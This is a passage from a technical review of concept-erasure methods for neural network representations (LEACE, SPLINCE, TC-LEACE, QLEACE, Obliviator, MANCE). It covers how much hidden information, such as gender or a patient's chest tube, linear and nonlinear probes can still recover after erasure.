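where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ the number of fitting examples and $p$ the share in one class. The original strength of the concept does not appear, as long as it was large relative to the estimation error. If the classes are Gaussian, a probe that knew the remaining direction would reach an AUROC of $\Phi\big(\sqrt{(d-1)/(2n\,p(1-p))}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 768 dimensions and balanced classes, this is about 0.65 with 10,000 fitting examples and 0.55 with 100,000. A real probe should do somewhat worse, because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.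 A much higher score suggests another problem, such as new data that differ systematically from the fitting data.

Nonlinear probes recover far more than linear ones. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to predict concepts from text representations before and after LEACE.

| Data | Concept | Chance | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
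| GloVe word vectors | Gender, 2 classes | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GloVe word vectors | Gender, 3 classes | 33.3% | 100.0% | 81.1% |
| BERT vectors of biographies | Gender, 2 classes | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| DeepMoji vectors of tweets | Race, as inferred from dialect, 2 classes | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

The word-vector result casts particular doubt on whether linear erasure is enough. The labels (male-biased, female-biased or neutral) came from each word's position along a single gender direction, yet removing the linear information still left most of the concept recoverable.

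LEACE made gender harder to learn from the biographies' representations. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this by description length, which rises with the effort a probe needs to reach a given performance. LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while the nonlinear erasers they tested raised it to more than 190. A probe with little data or training may therefore detect less leakage than a determined user would find.

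He and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They erased facial attributes from four image models' representations of CelebA photographs, testing 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. Depending on the model, average AUROC on new photographs was 0.538 to 0.554 for a linear probe and 0.863 to 0.903 for a neural network with two hidden layers. Sampling error of the size estimated above could explain the linear probe's results but not the neural network's.

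### Leakage within task groups

A concept can leak within task groups even after the global linear test succeeds, as in this simplified version of a medical case that He and colleagues studied. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, $W$, without learning whether the patient has a chest tube, $Z$, which would disclose past treatment. Half the patients have a collapsed lung, and 90% of those patients have a tube, compared with 10% of the others.

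Let the representation be the pair $(W, Z)$. The difference in means between patients with and without a tube is $\delta = (0.8, 1)$. LEACE subtracts $\delta(Z - 0.5)$, which makes the second coordinate constant and turns the first into $W - 0.8(Z - 0.5)$:

| Collapsed lung | Tube | Share of patients | First coordinate before | First coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 45% | 0 | 0.4 |
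| No | Yes | 5% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 1 | 0.6 |

Patients with and without a tube now both average 0.5, so the global guarantee holds. But within either diagnosis, the first coordinate now identifies the tube perfectly, whereas before the edit it added nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already indicated. The edit also brings the scores of treated patients with a collapsed lung (0.6) close to those of healthy patients without a tube (0.4), which makes the treated cases harder to detect.

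The problem is general. Let $q$ be the share of examples with $W = 1$. For each task class $w$, let $\pi_w$ be the share with $Z = 1$, $\mu_w$ the mean of the erased representation and $c_w$ its covariance with $Z$ within that class. Setting the overall covariance to zero requires

$$(1 - q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -q(1 - q)(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the task and the concept are associated, $\pi_1 - \pi_0$ is nonzero. If the representation still carries a linear task signal, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is nonzero too. If both hold, at least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must be nonzero, so a linear probe can find the concept within the corresponding task class. No eraser avoids this, because the equation applies to any representation that satisfies the global condition.

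He and colleagues tested the real version on 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis can't help predict the tube, an attacker who saw only the representations reached an AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE, down from 0.870 before. Logistic regression alone reached 0.606. Across all the X-rays, the attacker reached 0.804 after LEACE, while the diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so comparing those two figures would suggest that nothing beyond the diagnosis had leaked.

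Part of that linear leakage was sampling error. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released images, which removes the global sampling error, logistic regression still scored 0.564 at detecting the tube among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Nonlinear attackers could also still find the tube, even though the edit reduced a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's AUROC for the diagnosis fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

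One possible remedy is to protect the task signal explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proposed SPLINCE for this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). It gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE and also keeps the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged, while changing the representation as little as those two constraints allow. In their experiments on biographies and toxic text, SPLINCE tended to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better when the task and the concept were strongly correlated.

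SPLINCE does not prevent leakage within task groups. It keeps the linear task signal, so the right-hand side of the equation is always nonzero when the task and the concept are associated. In the chest-tube example, it keeps the same combination as LEACE, $W - 0.8Z$, and multiplies it by 25/9 in the first coordinate. This makes the signal larger, but the tube is exactly as easy to identify within each diagnosis. An unregularised linear classifier retrained to its optimum also makes the same predictions after either edit. SPLINCE is therefore more useful where the size of the signal matters, as it does for a regularised classifier or for later layers that stay fixed.

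He and colleagues instead changed the goal with TC-LEACE, which applies the LEACE formula to the concept within each task class. This removes up to two directions when both labels are binary. In the chest-tube example, it leaves $W$ unchanged and replaces the second coordinate with a prediction from $W$, so the result reveals only what the diagnosis already reveals. On the hospital data, the linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis recovered to 0.865, while leakage within diagnosis groups stayed about the same as under LEACE (0.767).

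The global guarantee no longer holds for TC-LEACE, so an audit that ignores the diagnosis would rate it as worse. Its advantage on CelebA appeared mainly for strongly associated pairs, and the improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of task label and concept. Only 170 of the hospital's X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimates for that group are unreliable.

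In the same study, He and colleagues tested a published method that makes the same calculation as Oracle LEACE, and it backfired in practice. Within diagnosis groups, a neural network detected the tube better from the edited representations than from the unedited ones for all three image models. In one case, its AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.946.

### Leakage through a classifier's outputs

A multiclass classifier usually converts its linear scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. This step can make a guarded concept linear again. In the earlier four-quadrant example, put equally large clusters at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and let the first and third have the concept. The classifier that predicts the quadrant can use the scores

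$$\alpha(x_1 + x_2),\quad \alpha(-x_1 + x_2),\quad \alpha(-x_1 - x_2),\quad \alpha(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities of the first and third clusters add up to 0.79 for every point with the concept and 0.21 for every point without it. With $\alpha = 2$, the sums are 0.96 and 0.04. A linear probe on the probabilities therefore separates the groups perfectly.

The softmax, like the two ReLU units, puts existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for any guarded data in which straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single value of the concept, some multiclass classifier reveals almost all of the concept. The theorem doesn't show that training on a real task will produce such a classifier, so the outputs must be tested separately.

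The baseline for that test should be the true task label, because even correct predictions carry whatever information the label carries about the erased concept. In the X-ray study, a neural network's score for a collapsed lung predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.880, just below the 0.886 from the diagnosis itself. This gave no evidence that the score leaked more than the diagnosis did, but the task had only two classes, so the multiclass case remains untested there.

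### The cost to related concepts

Erasing one concept can damage another that the network stores in a similar direction. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors for the concept to keep and the concept to erase, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Here $\rho$ measures the overlap of two directions in the network, which can differ from the correlation between the labels. An exact linear edit $P$ would satisfy $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. Now consider $u - \rho v$, the part of $u$ perpendicular to $v$. Its length is $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, and

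$$P(u - \rho v) = u,$$

which has length 1. The edit therefore has to stretch some vectors by at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

Samanta and colleagues prove this bound and show that it is attainable. The bound is about 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 7.1 at $\rho = 0.99$. Noise or other features along the stretched direction grow by the same factor, which can disturb later layers even when both constraints hold exactly. At $\rho = 1$ or $-1$, the two directions lie on the same line, and no linear edit can separate them.

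SPLINCE meets this bound in the chest-tube example. The directions of covariance with the diagnosis and the tube are proportional to $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$, so their cosine is 40/41. Keeping one direction and deleting the other requires a projection that can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 4.6.

LEACE is not constrained to preserve $u$, a concept that matters to the user, so it can delete part of $u$ if this makes the edit smaller. Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in their autoencoders, where two features pointed in opposite directions. Fitting LEACE to one feature reduced that feature's AUROC to 0.502 but raised the other's reconstruction error from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

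Users can measure this damage before they commit to an edit. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared how well a probe predicts one concept before and after LEACE erases another. They reported what fraction of the probe's advantage over a constant guess was lost. They also trained a transformation to disentangle the concepts. Applying existing erasure methods after this transformation raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, at similar levels of leakage. This suggests that some of the damage comes from how a network arranges its concepts and that further training can reduce it.

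### Training with an eraser in place

All these results concern networks that stay fixed while someone edits their representations. If training continues, the network can adapt to the eraser. *LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into training, but leaves open whether gradient descent would "circumvent" it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. Even without nonlinear encoding, further training may change the class means so that a fixed eraser no longer removes the difference between them.

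Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, addressed the moving means by refitting LEACE every five epochs (passes through the training data). Their network compresses images for transmission over a noisy channel. It uses a separate eraser for each task label, and the receiver selects one based on an initial prediction of the label. They compared refitting during training with fitting the erasers once afterward.

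On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling while hiding gender, the refitted version classified 86.3% of images correctly, compared with 60.7% for erasure after training. On FairFace, where the task was to classify gender while hiding race, the figures were 75.6% and 52.7%.

The gain was in task accuracy rather than privacy. On CelebA, a linear probe for gender reached 53.8% with refitting and 50.2% with erasure after training, which had the advantage of being fitted to the final representations. Nonlinear attackers did about equally well against both versions, with accuracies of 54.8% and 56.0% on CelebA and 16.2% and 16.1% on FairFace, where chance is 14.3%. The large loss from erasing after training is unusual, since LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only two points in the BERT experiment. One possible reason is that the refitted version's classifier was trained on projected representations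 and could adapt to them.

An ablation makes it even harder to credit LEACE with the low leakage. When Eid and colleagues switched off every privacy component, including LEACE, the nonlinear attacker's accuracy on CelebA was 55.3%, the same as for the full system. The compression needed for transmission may already have discarded most of the information about gender. Eid and colleagues state that a network can route information around a fixed eraser, but they did not measure this by training a network against one, so the question from *LEACE* remains open.

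## Trying to remove quadratic and other nonlinear information

When two classes share a mean but differ in spread, as in the earlier example where $x^2$ separated them, LEACE has nothing to remove. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived the smallest edit that makes the spreads equal as well, and tested what neural networks could still learn afterwards.

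### Matching covariances as well as means

A quadratic predictor computes a weighted sum of the entries of $X$ and their pairwise products, plus a constant. Its average over a class depends only on the class's mean and covariance. If these are the same for every class, then by the Jensen's inequality argument from the linear case, no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. Quirke and Belrose also prove the converse for log loss, that the means and covariances must match if no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess.

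Their eraser, QLEACE, meets this condition with the smallest mean squared change. It uses optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. In one dimension, the smallest mean squared change that takes a class's standard deviation from $\sigma_i$ to $s$ is $(\sigma_i - s)^2$, achieved by scaling the class around its mean by $s/\sigma_i$. The average change across classes is smallest when $s$ is the average of their standard deviations, weighted by class frequency. Two equally common classes with standard deviations 1 and 3 are therefore scaled by 2 and 2/3, which gives both a standard deviation of 2.

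In higher dimensions, every class moves to the overall mean $\mu$ and to a shared covariance $\bar\Sigma$ that solves

$$\bar\Sigma = \sum_i p_i\,\big(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2},$$

where $p_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the share and covariance of class $i$. An iterative algorithm finds $\bar\Sigma$. With $m_i$ for the class mean, the map for class $i$ is then

$$T_i(x) = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}(x - m_i) + \mu.$$

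QLEACE needs the label because it applies a different map to each class. Suppose both classes in the one-dimensional example have mean zero. A value of 1 must move to 2 if it comes from the narrow class and to 2/3 if from the wide one. A single affine map would scale both standard deviations by the same factor, so one would stay three times the other unless the map sent every point to the same value.

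Like Oracle LEACE, QLEACE uses the label and can therefore add information. If both classes originally range from −6 to 6, and editing changes the ranges to −12 to 12 for one class and −4 to 4 for the other, then any value above 4 or below −4 must come from the class whose range was widened. Images have similar limits because pixel values lie between 0 and 255. QLEACE turns the box of possible images into a differently slanted box for each class, and a flexible enough network can learn these shapes.

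Matching covariances also leaves all higher-order information in place. Suppose three independent numbers are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the class is their product. Within each class, every number averages zero and no two are correlated, so QLEACE changes nothing, and the product still identifies the class perfectly. Matching the averages of triple products as well would block cubic predictors, but a 768-dimensional representation has about 76 million distinct triple products, compared with about 295,000 pairwise ones. Estimating that many averages reliably would take far more data.

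### Two substitutes for the exact method

ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) applies the same edit to every class. After running LEACE, it finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average over classes and deletes the direction that contributes most to that difference. It then recomputes the covariances and repeats until it has deleted a chosen number of directions. Like LEACE, it can't add information about the label, but some quadratic information usually remains. In the one-dimensional example, removing all of it would require deleting the only coordinate.

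The second substitute edits the dataset directly, using gradient-based optimisation on the pixel values to reduce the differences between class means, the differences between class covariances, and the distance from the original images. The edited images remain easy to recognise. However, the method produces no function that could edit a new image. It also uses the labels, so it could in principle add information.

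### Training networks on erased images

Quirke and Belrose erased the image class from three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN, and then trained networks from scratch to predict the class. They measured difficulty by description length, which here is the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data. A higher value means the class is harder to learn. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 after scaling each pixel to mean zero and variance one. The MLP is a plain feedforward network, LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the other two are modern image classifiers.

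| Network | Untouched | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the class much harder to learn for the MLP and much easier for ConvNeXt. In both modern architectures, it slowed early learning more than any other method, so stopping after ten epochs would have made it look like the strongest eraser. After about 16 epochs, the loss fell suddenly, and it ended lower than for networks trained on unedited images. QLEACE can also backfire in simpler networks, as it did in every two- and three-layer MLP on CIFARNet.

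Quirke and Belrose conclude that all their quadratic methods backfired, but they report no backfiring for the gradient-based method in their results section. The table supports the results section, since the gradient-based method raised description length for all four networks. The method was weaker than QLEACE on the MLP, which they take as a sign that some quadratic information may have survived.

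ConvNeXt had a slightly lower description length on images treated with ALF-QLEACE than on untouched images. Since this method can't add information, it must have made the existing information easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose suggest that deleting high-variance directions acts like data augmentation, but their test was inconclusive.

The paper recommends caution with quadratic erasure and describes LEACE as a reliable way to slow learning. LEACE did raise description length for every network in the table, but the increase of 0.11 for ConvNeXt was within the reported uncertainty.

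### Removing dependence in a kernel feature space

Another approach replaces squares and products with a much larger set of nonlinear features. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and each kernel corresponds to a long, often infinite, list of features. Earlier kernel erasers applied linear erasure to these features. *LEACE* noted that erasers fitted with one kernel did not work well against other kernels. Linear erasure also does not guard against a probe that applies a further nonlinear function to the edited features.

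Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead try to make the edited representation statistically independent of the concept. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between features of the representation and features of the label. For a rich enough kernel, its exact value is zero only when the two are independent. The estimate from $n$ examples is

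$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ contain the similarities between every pair of representations and every pair of labels, and $H$ subtracts the means. Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network, the encoder, so that its output has low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original representation, the encoder's own input and, if available, the task label.
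2. Compute kernel features of that output, discard every combination that covaries with the concept, and keep the remaining combinations that relate most strongly to the information worth preserving. These become the input to the next encoder.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on BERT representations of biographies and tweets, measuring leakage by the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance, while the best competing methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and setup.

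In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured how well a classifier could predict profession from the biographies after gender was erased. When Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, profession accuracy was about 61% if Obliviator had used profession labels and 56% if it had not. In the earlier experiment, LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only about two points, but nonlinear probes could still predict gender.

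The amount of task information lost during erasure varies with the model and the data. When given task labels, Obliviator lost little sentiment information when it erased race from the tweets, and little profession information from the representations of DeepSeek's 7B model. Akbari and colleagues found that the loss grew when they skewed the sample so that race and sentiment were more strongly associated.

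### Following a probe's gradient

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, train a nonlinear probe and move each representation in directions that affect its prediction. Unlike Obliviator, which can change the number of dimensions, MANCE returns vectors of the original size that can go back into the network. The method assumes that natural representations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts. The strongest version, MANCE++, works as follows:

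1. Apply LEACE to equalise the class means.
2. Find the two directions in which the class covariances differ most and project them away.
3. Train a neural network to predict the concept, and compute the gradient of its prediction for each representation.
4. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. Project the gradient onto these directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
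5. Reduce the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most 10% of the average distance to those neighbours.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

Avitan and colleagues tested this in 119 settings: three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 facial attributes, each with two sets of control concepts. They limited how far accuracy on the control concepts could fall, and reported how much more accurate a new nonlinear probe was than always guessing the most common class. The table gives the averages for the language models in percentage points, and the number of settings (out of 39) in which each method stayed within the limit.

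| Method | Control loss up to 1 point | Control loss up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and covariance step | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

The extra rounds helped more for some concepts than for others. For sycophancy, the first two steps had already brought the probe to chance. For gender, the probe was still 14.8 points above chance after those steps, and the later rounds reduced this to 1.0. For the safety of responses, the later rounds reduced it from 11.5 points to 0.2. On faces, when the control attributes were those most correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within a one-point loss for only 19 of 40 attributes, and Obliviator did so for two.

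The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain because it stayed within the one-point limit in only 13 of the 39 language settings, according to another table in the same paper. The test of the manifold constraint both removed the projection onto local directions and replaced the individual limits on step size with one fixed step, so the gain could come from either.

The near-zero leakage may also be an underestimate. The probe that measured it had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, while the probe inside the eraser had 512 units and trained for 800. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues also picked the round with the lowest leakage on the same test data they used to report the result. They acknowledge that their figures apply to a fixed probe and are not guaranteed to hold for others. The same caution applies to the company d_model, which reports that its language-model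 agents invented erasers that outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes, because a search for edits that score well against one probe may find edits that fail against another.

MANCE also takes more computation. Fitting and applying it took about eight minutes in one test, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and every new input requires a search for its nearest neighbours.

### Defeating every probe

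LEACE's theorem covers every linear predictor, including those that nobody has trained. But a failed nonlinear probe shows only that one architecture, trained one way on limited data, did not find the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the person applying it knows in detail how the data were generated.

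They argue that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Without the key, there would be no way to tell which parts of the encrypted data to change. If a known program generated the data, one could instead remove the link between the concept and the representation in the program itself.

An ordinary probe couldn't break the encryption either, so such a representation would pass any practical test. But the information could still be recovered with the key, which later layers of the same network could have, because they were trained alongside the layers that produced the representation. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that networks encode gender or part of speech this way. It does show a limit of HSIC, though. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth enough to detect from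 a finite sample, and encryption would violate that assumption.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines what is possible when the distributions are known. It assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, more of them than concept classes, and that no representation occurs in more than one class. Write $R$ for the edited representation. If $R$ carries no information about the concept, then the information it retains about the original satisfies

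$$I(R; X) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

The right-hand side is the average number of bits needed to identify the original representation when its class is known. The paper reaches this limit when the representations within each class have the same list of probabilities, in any order. For example, let one class contain $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the other $x_3$ and $x_4$, with all four equally likely. Sending $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one output and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another hides the class and retains one bit, the maximum.

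If the probabilities differ, the paper says that perfect erasure is still possible but the limit is out of reach. This is true for an eraser that always sends the same input to the same output, but a randomised one can reach the limit. Suppose $x_3$ now has probability 3/4 within its class and $x_4$ has 1/4. Use three outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

| Original | Class | Probability within class | Output |
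|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1/2 | always $a$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | $b$ or $c$, equally often |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 3/4 | $a$ two-thirds of the time, otherwise $b$ |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 1/4 | always $c$ |

Both classes produce $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so no probe can tell the classes apart. But anyone who knows the class can recover the original exactly, so the edit retains as much information as the limit allows.

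Retaining the maximum number of bits doesn't make a representation useful for a particular task. In the equal-probability example, an eraser could pair female nurses with male nurses or with male engineers. Both pairings retain one bit, but only the first lets a classifier recognise nurses without knowing their gender. The method also requires knowing the probabilities. For real embeddings of words and text, the researchers had to estimate these from samples, so the exact guarantee no longer applied. The method still leaked less than the alternatives they tested.

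Simai and colleagues train a neural network encoder that turns $X$ into $R$, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct $X$ from $R$ and the concept label. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the HSIC between $R$ and the label. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, $R$ only needs to carry everything else. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $R$ is exactly independent of the concept, then $R$ retains as much information about $X$ as any deterministic representation that is independent of the concept can.

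Independence already implies that every probe fails, so the theorem's contribution is to show how much other information survives. Simai and colleagues state that it doesn't show that training reaches either condition. In experiments on BERT representations of biographies, they reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%, well above Obliviator's 61%. These accuracies were again measured with particular probes.

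The theorem also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth preserving. Gender and profession violate this assumption, because some professions employ far more women than men. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations caused only small losses. Strong associations, however, cause a loss that no eraser can avoid. In the earlier chest-tube example, 90% of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 10% of the others. If a representation contains no information about the tube, a classifier that uses it must diagnose a collapsed lung equally often in patients with and without a tube. Its accuracy can be at most 60%, however good the original representation was.
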